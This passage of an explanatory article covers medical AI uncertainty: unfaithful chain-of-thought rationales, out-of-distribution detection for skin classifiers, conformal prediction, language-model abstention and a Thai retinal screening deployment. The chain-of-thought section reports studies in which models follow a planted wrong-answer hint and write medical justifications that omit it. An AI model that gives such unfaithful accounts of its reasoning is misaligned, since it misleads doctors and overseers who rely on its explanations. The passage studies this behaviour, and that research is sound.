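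The tasks also differed. In the X-ray study, participants only had to confirm or reject a finding the AI had already named. The radiologists had to type a diagnosis, which may have made them think about the case before accepting the model's answer, though neither study tested this.

Both studies are still consistent with the idea that fluent text makes people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. Bad advice harms experts less, though they may also benefit less when the advice is good. In a study of brain MRI reported in AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, a language model helped readers less the more experience they had.

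### Why a written rationale need not be faithful

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. If it writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer also depends on the question, so it may rest on something in the question that the reasoning doesn't mention.

In the melanoma case, the model named the disease in its opening sentences and then listed the findings, so the written reasoning could not have produced the diagnosis. It was called step-by-step reasoning, but it was a justification written afterwards. The X-ray system also predicted a finding first, then generated text to go with it. Newer models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, but users may not see it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out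 that many products show only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model.

Researchers can test faithfulness without access to a model's inner workings by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that names a wrong answer. If the model switches from A to the hinted answer, C, the hint very probably caused the change. A faithful rationale for C should mention the hint. A rationale that cites only the patient's symptoms leaves out the deciding factor.

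Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and three leading models from 2025. The hint was a blunt statement such as "The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose the wrong answer named in the hint | Mentioned the hint when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
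| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The models therefore gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, and usually wrote a medical justification for them. The team counted mentions of the hint with a program that searches for certain phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones. A model might also reasonably treat such a hint as reliable information from the examiner, which would justify following the hint but not omitting it from the explanation.

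Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. In another test, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. When B was the wrong answer to the next question, the models chose it only 1 or 2% of the time.

A third test gave weaker evidence. The team blacked out the parts of a question that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the reasoning was often unfaithful. But a model can use a step without needing it to reach the answer. A patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung probably has pneumonia even if someone hides the cough. The team also argues that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, but this compares the rate at which wrong answers improved with the rate at which right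 answers got worse, and the two groups were very unequal. ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Researchers also disagree about what the hint test proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One defence of this view is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, like the heat map that correctly showed a model's reliance on bones. For example, the hint might have led the model to give more weight to a symptom, and the rationale may truthfully report that the symptom mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) reruns a model from different points in its reasoning to see whether a hint changes the answer in one step or through a small bias that builds up along the way. For a doctor, though, an explanation that omits the factor that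 decided the answer can be as harmful as a false one.

Hospital records contain many hints. A referral letter may say that a senior colleague suspects a pulmonary embolism. This resembles an appeal to expert opinion, one of the six hints in *Lie to Me* (2026). If the model adopts this suspicion and justifies it with the patient's symptoms, the radiologist appears to have two independent opinions but has only one. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a study of biased prompts on radiology exam questions. One of the study's researchers recommends testing how easily models are misled as well as what they know.

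### What a doctor can check

A doctor can use written reasoning without knowing whether it is faithful, by treating it as an argument about the patient instead of a report on the model. The doctor checks whether the stated facts are true and whether they support the diagnosis. In the melanoma case, a radiologist can look for the masses in the eye socket and liver. One of the model's steps is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description contains no laboratory result to confirm the diagnosis, only a statement that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. Anyone who compares this step with the description can spot the error, even though the diagnosis was right.

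Written reasoning works best when it names specific findings and their location. In the X-ray study, text combined with a heat map was the most useful type of explanation when good explanations came with right suggestions and poor explanations with wrong ones. Participants' accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without any explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone, presumably because they could read a description of the AI's supposed finding and see its location. The extra reading took about seven seconds per image.

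Checking the facts in a rationale is not enough, however. In the case of the woman with the chest tumour, readers could have confirmed everything the rationale said about the appearance of the mass and still reached the wrong diagnosis. They also needed to ask which other diseases look like that and which findings count against a sarcoma. This takes medical knowledge, so a patient may be unable to check a rationale that an experienced radiologist can.

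When a claim rests on medical literature instead of the scan, the doctor needs a source. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), Ben Shitrit and colleagues had expert physicians assess language models' answers to complex medical questions. According to a 2026 MedINT press release of the same title, the physicians' satisfaction with the answers did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness. Some of the citations in the answers were invented, and others were unrelated to the question.

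MedINT has an interest in this result. It sells a platform that helps clinicians verify the sources behind AI answers, its clinical team worked on the study, and the release lists the lead author as a media contact. The finding about satisfaction is still plausible, since the radiologists also rated all three formats about equally helpful even though the formats produced different results, and the intensive care doctors' ratings of explanations did not predict how the explanations affected prescribing.

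If citations are links, a doctor can find out within seconds that a cited paper doesn't exist. Finding out that a real paper doesn't support the claim takes longer, unless the system displays the relevant passage. But links only help people who click them. According to a figure Lack and colleagues cite, less than 1% of Google users click a link to check the AI summary above their search results. Doctors making a treatment decision may be more careful, but on a busy ward they don't have much time to check.

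Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. This would prevent some misplaced trust but also remove the findings and sources that a doctor can check. It seems better for developers to keep these and stop presenting the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

None of these checks would reveal that a model had copied a suspicion from the referral letter. A hospital could guard against this by running the model twice, with and without the suspected diagnosis, and showing the radiologist both answers when they differ.

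## The skin-disease classifier and conditions it was never taught

An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of diseases, so it will misdiagnose every patient whose disease isn't on the list. In dermatology that could be a lot of patients. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) cites a study in which hundreds of skin conditions, each too rare for a model to learn separately, together made up about 20% of cases.

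*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes a system that Guha Roy and Ren worked on at Google. The system diagnoses 26 common skin conditions and is meant to flag patients who have something else, so that it can abstain or defer to a dermatologist. It detects unknown conditions better than the method the team compared it with, but still makes many mistakes.

### Why a classifier always picks a disease it knows

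A neural network first gives each disease on its list a score, which can be any number. Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of a disease = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the diseases on the list)

Suppose a classifier trained on three diseases gives a photograph scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by 58.3 gives probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

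If the patient has a fourth disease, the output is still 94% for the first one, because the formula always divides 100% among the three known diseases. The 94% means only that the first disease fits the photograph much better than the other two.

The formula also ignores how low the scores are overall, because only the differences between them affect the percentages. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would produce exactly the same percentages as the first set, even though such low scores might indicate that none of the three diseases fits well. Energy-based detectors therefore use the sum before the division, which is 58.3 for the first set of scores and about 0.003 for the second.

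An explanation might not expose the mistake either. If the fourth disease causes a rash, a heat map will probably highlight the rash, which is where a dermatologist would look too.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. Most methods calculate a score for each patient and flag the patient if the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest method flags a patient if the highest class probability is below a threshold, such as 70%. This works when an unknown condition looks a little like several known ones, so that the probability is spread among them. It fails in the example above, where the highest probability is 94%, well over any sensible threshold. It also flags patients whose disease is on the list but hard to diagnose, such as someone whose mole could be a nevus or a melanoma.

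Other methods measure how far a new patient is from the training data. Before calculating any scores, a network condenses the photograph into a list of numbers called features. The detector compares the new patient's features with those of the training patients and flags anyone who is far from all of them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. If patients with eczema average 50 on a feature, with a standard deviation of 5, a patient at 70 is four standard deviations away.

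This depends on the network having useful features, but training rewards features that separate the known diseases from each other. A network that distinguishes nevus from melanoma by colour and outline may have no feature for the scaly skin of a fungal infection, so it could place the infection among the moles.

Developers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and flag patients for whom the networks give different answers. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer on familiar images, but their answers may diverge on unfamiliar ones. However, the networks all learn from the same photographs, so if one misclassifies an unknown condition as eczema, the others may well do the same.

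### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Disagreement between networks also helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) calls aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as missing measurements or mislabelled examples. If a photograph is blurred, for instance, further training cannot restore the lost detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model. When it is caused by a shortage of training examples, more examples would reduce it.

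One way to calculate both uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the probability of melanoma and the only alternative is nevus, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average probability. The average of the individual networks' entropies is the part due to noisy data, and the rest is due to missing knowledge. Here are three invented photographs judged by an ensemble of two networks:

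| Photograph | Melanoma, network 1 | Melanoma, network 2 | Total uncertainty | From noisy data | From missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred mole | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unusual mole | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Fungal infection | 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average probability of melanoma is 50% for both moles, but the doctor should respond to them differently. The doctor should retake the blurred photograph but refer the patient with the unusual mole to a specialist, since the networks would probably disagree just as much about another photograph of it.

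The fungal infection gets the lowest uncertainty of the three, although neither possible answer is right. The ensemble reveals missing knowledge only when its networks' predictions differ. Here both networks gave a 95% probability of nevus, so the calculation shows no missing knowledge.

### Unfamiliar diseases, people and devices

A case can be unfamiliar because of the disease, the patient population or the device, and each needs a different remedy. If the disease is unfamiliar, the correct diagnosis isn't on the classifier's list, so a person has to make it. If the population is unfamiliar, the diagnosis may be on the list but harder to recognise. For example, eczema looks different on dark skin than on light skin, and a classifier trained mostly on light skin may miss it. In that case, the developers need to collect more varied photographs and repeat external validation. If the camera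 is the problem, a clinic may only need to adjust its settings or use another one.

A single outlier score doesn't show which of these has happened. A clinic that buys a new camera might get a flag for every patient, even if the diagnoses are still correct, and the staff would soon learn to ignore them. But an unfamiliar source can also ruin predictions about a familiar disease, as it did with the COVID-19 detectors.

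Researchers distinguish between near and far cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines a near case as one from the same dataset but from a class that was absent in training, such as a disease the developers held back. A far case comes from a different kind of imaging. Far cases are much easier to detect, so a detector's results are hard to interpret without knowing which kind it was tested on.

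*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports that its detector correctly judged 99 of 100 images. Half were brain MRI scans, and the rest were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The paper notes that the test did not yet include other common types of scan, such as brain CT, or damaged MRI images. A brain MRI scan showing an abscess, which can look like a tumour, would be even harder for the detector.

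Detectors for images very different from the training data are still useful. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how photographs of the outside of the eye, or chest X-rays, can get into a system that analyzes images of the retina. The system may then output a probability of eye disease for a chest X-ray. The paper examines whether simple methods are enough to catch such images, since hospitals take images under standard conditions. But a filter that catches every chest X-ray may still miss a retinal image showing a rare disease.

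### How Google used rare diseases in training

Google's team chose the hard version of the problem. They counted a skin condition as common if they had at least 100 samples of it, which left 199 rare conditions, some with only one sample. They then divided the rare conditions into three groups, so that none of those in the test set appeared in training:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
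| Common conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Samples of common conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Samples of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The team hoped that training a network on 68 rare conditions would make it better at recognising that rare conditions outside the training set are not among the 26 common ones. A popular method, the reject bucket, gives all the rare training conditions one extra label, "other". But these conditions may have little in common apart from being rare, so it could be hard for a network to learn what "other" looks like.

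The team's method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives each rare condition its own label, for a total of 94. It also changes the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. For each training image, the calculation works as follows:

1. The network gives each of the 94 conditions a probability.
2. The fine loss is −ln(probability of the correct condition). It is 0 if the network gives that condition 100%, and grows as the probability falls.
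3. Adding up the probabilities of the 26 common conditions gives the probability that the condition is common. The remaining 68 give the probability that it is rare.
4. The coarse loss is −ln(probability of the correct group, common or rare).
5. The total loss is the fine loss plus the coarse loss multiplied by a weight that the developers choose.

An invented example with only four conditions shows what the coarse loss adds. The patient has rare condition X.

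| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema (common) | 50% | 20% |
| Psoriasis (common) | 10% | 10% |
| X (rare, correct) | 10% | 10% |
| Y (rare) | 30% | 60% |
| Fine loss | −ln(0.10) = 2.30 | −ln(0.10) = 2.30 |
| Coarse loss | −ln(0.40) = 0.92 | −ln(0.70) = 0.36 |

Both networks give the correct condition a probability of only 10%, so their fine loss is the same. Network B has a lower coarse loss because it puts most of the probability on rare conditions, even though it favours the wrong one. Mistaking one rare condition for another is a much smaller error here than mistaking it for eczema, since the doctor will get a flag for either rare condition.

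For a new patient, the outlier score is the total probability the system assigns to the rare conditions. If the patient has one of the 65 conditions missing from training, none of the 94 labels is correct. The method works if most of the probability still goes to the rare-condition labels.

Guha Roy and Ren evaluated detection with the AUROC, which here measures how well the outlier score ranks unseen conditions above common ones. They tried four ways of preparing the network before it learned the skin conditions. ImageNet and BiT-L use labelled everyday photographs, and BiT-L uses far more of them. SimCLR and MICLe learn from images without labels.

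| Preparation | Reject bucket | Hierarchical outlier detection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 77.0% | 2.3 points |
| BiT-L | 75.6% | 79.4% | 3.8 points |
| SimCLR | 75.2% | 77.2% | 2.0 points |
| MICLe | 76.7% | 78.8% | 2.1 points |

The new method did better in all four comparisons, which is good evidence that the change in the loss helps, but the improvement is modest. Guha Roy and Ren emphasise the rise from 75.6% to 79.4%, the largest of the four, but the best result with a reject bucket was 76.7%, so the best versions of the two methods differ by 2.7 points. Even at 79.4%, a sample of a common condition gets a higher outlier score than a sample of an unseen one about one time in five.

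The team improved its results by combining networks. An ordinary ensemble consists of copies of one design, which tend to fail on the same cases. The team instead combined networks that differed in their preparation and loss function. This diverse ensemble was better than the ordinary one at detecting unseen conditions and diagnosing common ones.

The test is unavoidably limited because its "unseen" conditions are diseases that dermatologists had already recognised and labelled, and their images came from the same collection as the training images. It shows how the system handles known but rare diseases, but not how it would handle a new disease or photographs from another clinic.

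### What a flag costs

Setting a detector to miss fewer patients makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic and 50 of them have conditions the classifier was never taught. The detector catches 80% of these 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen condition | 40 | 10 |
| Known condition | 95 | 855 |

The clinic gets 135 flags, of which 40 (about 30%) are right. Each of the 10 missed patients gets a wrong diagnosis from the list.

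To judge such trade-offs, Guha Roy and Ren assign penalties. A wrong diagnosis gets a penalty of 1, whether the patient's condition is common or unseen. Abstaining on a patient with a common condition gets a penalty of 0.5, because the user has to seek further guidance. Correct diagnoses and correct abstentions get no penalty. On the test set, their system had a lower total penalty than the reject bucket at every threshold.

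That comparison shows which of the two detectors is better, but a clinic also needs to know whether to use one at all. In the example, the 10 missed patients and 95 false flags cost:

10 × 1 + 95 × 0.5 = 57.5

Without a detector, all 50 patients with unseen conditions would get a wrong diagnosis, for a total penalty of 50. That is slightly lower than the penalty with the detector, but it leaves out misdiagnoses among the 95 patients. Some of them would also have been misdiagnosed, because unusual-looking cases of common diseases are hard to classify. The detector is worth using if there are at least eight such patients, which seems likely.

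The result also depends on how common the unseen conditions are. If they make up 20% of patients, as in the study that Guha Roy and Ren cite, the same detector would reduce the cost from 200 to 80, not counting misdiagnoses of common conditions.

The penalties matter just as much. They are meant to reflect the effect on users' trust, and Guha Roy and Ren call them simplifications. Mistaking a rare cancer for eczema carries the same penalty as mistaking one harmless rash for another. If the penalty for each missed unseen condition were 10 instead of 1, the detector in the original example would reduce the total penalty from 500 to 147.5. A clinic should therefore set its own penalties before choosing a threshold, and a clinic that sees many cancers should accept more false flags.

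The detector in this example is also much better than Google's. If the outlier scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 79.4% has to flag more than a third of the patients with known conditions to catch 80% of the unseen ones, which means about 360 false flags instead of 95. The diverse ensemble would do somewhat better, but a clinic might still have to refer too many patients for the classifier to save any work.

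### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

Another way to express uncertainty is to give the doctor several possible diagnoses, and more when the case is less clear. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees how often the diagnoses include the right one. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses it with language models, but it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

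The method needs a calibration set, a group of patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set 90% of the time. For each patient, the software calculates:

score = 1 − probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis

A high score means that the classifier did badly on that patient. The software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.85, the set for each new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with 60% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 10% for ringworm and 5% for scabies, the set is eczema and psoriasis.

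The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, nothing distinguishes this patient from them in advance. The score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest and getting into the set. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or not very accurate, although a bad classifier will produce large sets that don't help much.

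However, the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common forms of their disease, and the set is right for 95% of them, or 855. The other 100 have unusual forms, and the set is right for only 45. The total is 900 of 1,000, which meets the 90% guarantee, but a doctor who trusts that figure for patients with unusual forms will be wrong more than half the time.

The guarantee no longer holds when new patients differ from the calibration patients, because their scores are no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose the hospital calibrated its system only on patients with conditions on the list, and 20% of its new patients have something else. No set can contain the right diagnosis for these patients. Even if the system still reaches 90% for the rest, the overall figure falls to:

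0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

The sets don't necessarily get larger when a patient has a disease the classifier wasn't taught, so the doctor may get no warning. If the classifier gives a patient with a fourth disease probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% for the three it was taught, the set will contain only one diagnosis, just as it would for a patient whose diagnosis is certain. Changes in the population or the device can also break the guarantee. A hospital can then recalibrate with its own recent patients if it has enough confirmed diagnoses, but this doesn't add missing diseases to the list.

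### Language models and questions without a right answer

A language model doesn't have a fixed list of diseases, so it can write that no diagnosis fits or that it needs more information. Researchers have tested whether models do this, mostly with altered exam questions.

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a test of how often a model recognises that the right answer is missing from the options or that the question cannot be answered from the information given. All twelve models tested consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent.

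Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint from May, reports results for two OpenAI models on the 1,373 questions of the same test:

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

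GPT-5.5 overstated its overall accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with 23 for GPT-4.1 nano. Its confidence was also a much better guide to whether an answer was correct. It was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 nano. But GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the missing answers and nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence remained high when it was wrong. Because GPT-4.1 nano is a small, cheap model, the comparison exaggerates how much the best models have improved.

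Good average accuracy can therefore hide a specific weakness. In this test, a doctor who knew only that GPT-5.5 answers 85% of questions correctly would have overestimated its performance on the unanswerable ones.

A related experiment by Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 questions with "None of the other answers". PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes one of these questions, about a newborn with an inward-turning foot. The condition usually gets better without treatment, so the original answer was to reassure the parents. With that option gone, a model had to reject all the remaining options to answer correctly.

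The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that accuracy fell by 26.5 percentage points for Claude 3.5 and 38.2 for Llama 3.3. It reports smaller drops for models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, which lost 8.8 points, or six questions out of 68.

All of these models are now old. The conclusion in The Decoder's title is also too strong, because some of the errors could have a less damning explanation. Exam questions usually have a right answer among the specific options, so a model may choose the least bad one because that normally works. But this habit would be just as dangerous in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be among those the doctor suggested.

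### Questions with missing information

Patients rarely provide all the relevant facts at once. Machcha and colleagues imitated this by using a language model to remove essential details from medical exam questions. They tested models on the original and incomplete questions, with and without an option to abstain.

Adding the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty, measured by the size of the conformal sets, much more than removing the details did. For a doctor, however, a missing test result should matter more than the wording of the answer options. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often when they reasoned at length first.

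The team also asked human annotators which of the incomplete questions a model should decline to answer, and the annotators chose 77.55%. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those questions, and 71.43% of its abstentions were on them. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

The second part of this conclusion is well supported, but the first isn't. If the model had abstained at random, about 78% of its abstentions would have been appropriate, so 71% is no better than chance. The sample may also have been tiny, since the percentages fit a set of 49 questions in which abstaining was right for 38 and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly.

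Language models seem to struggle particularly at the start of a diagnosis, when much is still unknown. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* describes an April 2026 study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive information, but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. A doctor who has seen their accurate final diagnoses may not expect them to do so poorly earlier on.

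Making models abstain more often wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared physicians with models that graded answers to medical questions and could abstain. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but only some of the models did. The paper stresses that a wrong but definite grade gives no signal that a physician should review it. It also notes that counting abstentions doesn't show whether they occur where errors are likely.

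A hospital needs to know both a model's accuracy on the questions it answers and the share of questions it answers, since a model that abstains on everything never makes a mistake. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it instead abstains on 20 at random, it will be right on about 64 of the remaining 80, which is still 80%. If 15 of the 20 abstentions are questions it would have got wrong, it will be right on 75 of the remaining 80, or about 94%.

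### Evidence from clinical use

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from stored images and exam questions. *Yuan Liu*, Google Research's profile of a researcher who contributed to the dermatology work, says her earlier projects led to DermAssist, a tool for skin conditions, and to a dermatology feature in Google Lens. The profile doesn't mention the outlier detector, so these products are not evidence that the detector works in practice.

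Research in 2026 focuses more on clinical use. *CHILD* (2026) presents a method that involves a person in the detection and needs no retraining, which would make it easier to add to an existing system. Hospitals are already using language models. Griot, in *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models*, describes a chatbot with more than 1,000 users that is built into a hospital's electronic records. This makes the results on missing information more pressing, since records are often incomplete.

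A clinical trial would have to measure what happens to patients after the system assesses them, which a collection of images cannot show. In the example with 1,000 patients, someone at the clinic has to examine the 135 whom the system flags, and the trial should record how long they wait and what the examination finds. It should also follow the 865 patients without a flag. Only about 1% of them have an unseen condition, compared with 5% of all patients, so a doctor could reasonably be reassured when there is no flag. But if doctors then accept the classifier's diagnosis without looking closely, they are more likely to miss the 10 patients whose disease it was never taught.

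## Retinal screening in Thai clinics when the system declines to answer

Google's dermatology team assumed that declining to diagnose a patient is half as bad as giving a wrong diagnosis. Other Google researchers observed the effects of declining directly in Thailand, where nurses were using a screening system that often gave no result.

The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses therefore photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, which can take up to 10 weeks. *A Human-Centered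 Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that most nurses felt able to spot the disease but couldn't judge how severe it was.

The AI could in principle give a result within 10 minutes, and Google put its accuracy above 90%. Over eight months, the team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where it interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. The nurses hoped to learn from the system and to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

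### What the refusals cost

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. This rule is sensible because a blur or a dark area may hide damage. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of images rejected. If the system rejects 20% of images and each patient has one image per eye, between 20% and 40% of patients will have at least one image rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's images are rejected.

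At first, the study's rules required all these patients to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. A patient with healthy eyes but a dark photograph had to make the same trip as a patient with retinopathy. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and the trips were unnecessary. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections made the queues worse, because the system had to upload every image. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

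Refusals on this scale could also use up the specialist time that the system was meant to save. If Thailand met its 60% screening target and a fifth of the patients screened had to see a retinal specialist because of a poor image, there would be 540,000 such visits a year, or 2,700 for each of the 200 specialists.

A patient whose image the system rejects also loses the benefit of a same-day answer. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy in LMICs* describes a study in Rwanda in which more people attended the specialist clinic when they got a referral decision on the day of screening.

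According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral. The model's quality threshold could stay the same, since the change affected only what happened after a refusal.

A model that rejected fewer images would not remove the problem, because people also find some images unreadable. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, a human grader could not grade at least one eye in 72 of 587 patients.

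### Accuracy on the images that remain

Published accuracy figures often leave out images that the system declines to grade. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier test on images from the Thai screening programme, analysed 25,326 gradable images. Such a test measures how well the system reads good photographs, but not how many patients will receive a result.

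Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. For retinopathy that threatens vision, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the regional specialists.

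In that study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred. This figure includes patients with ungradable images as well as those with retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina or poor eyesight, so it can't show how many were referred only because of a bad photograph.

Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several supposed advantages of the AI "implied but unproven", including better attendance after referral and more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They add that more referrals may not help if the health system lacks specialists to see the patients.

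Google (2025) announced a partnership with the company Perceptra to screen one million underserved people in Thailand, and said that its model had already supported over 600,000 screenings worldwide. A later Google Research post reports over one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia. These totals are evidence of demand, but they may include screenings in which the system declined to give a diagnosis.

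### When to pass a case on

Deferral means abstaining and passing the case to a named person or process. In terms of expected harm, a system should defer when:

harm from the system's errors > harm from the specialist's errors + cost of delay

Suppose a patient's photograph is slightly blurred. The system's best answer is no referral, with a 5% chance that this misses serious disease. A missed case counts as 100 points of harm. A specialist would miss the disease 15% of the time, about the rate for the regional specialists in the Thai study. The trip to the specialist adds 2 points, and each week of waiting adds 0.5. All the figures except the 15% are invented, and the example ignores false alarms.

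With a two-week wait, the two options compare as follows:

system answers: 0.05 × 100 = 5 points

specialist decides: 0.05 × 0.15 × 100 + 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.75 points

The system should therefore defer. If the wait is ten weeks, the second figure rises to 7.75 points and the system should answer, even though the photograph and the risk are the same.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of missing disease, the system should defer when 100*p* is greater than 15*p* plus the cost of delay. The threshold is then the cost of delay divided by 85:

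| Arrangement | Cost of delay | Defer if the chance of missed disease is above |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist reviews the image remotely within a week, no trip | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Trip after two weeks | 3 | 3.5% |
| Trip after ten weeks | 7 | 8.2% |

When the queue is long, the rule therefore has the system answer in more of the doubtful cases. This may be the lesser harm, but shortening the queue would be better. The first row resembles the Thai team's change, which lets a cautious system refuse often with little harm to patients.

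The rule has two weaknesses. It needs a reliable estimate of *p*, which is hardest to get from a bad photograph, so a fixed quality threshold may be safer when much of the retina isn't visible. It also assigns the same harm to a week's wait for every patient, though the delay matters far more to someone who is losing sight. A clinic can reduce this harm by seeing the patients at highest risk first. *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* tested a similar idea at four Thai centres by scheduling patients' next screenings in order of predicted risk.

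The nurse can also take another photograph. Suppose this costs 0.1 points and produces a clear image half the time, and that the system misses 9% of disease on clear images. For the patient with a two-week wait, the expected harm is:

0.1 + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.09 × 100) + 0.5 × 3.75 ≈ 2.2 points

That is well below the 3.75 points for immediate deferral, so the nurse should try again first. But if the patient has a cataract that clouds every photograph, the second attempt only wastes time.

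### Learning when to defer

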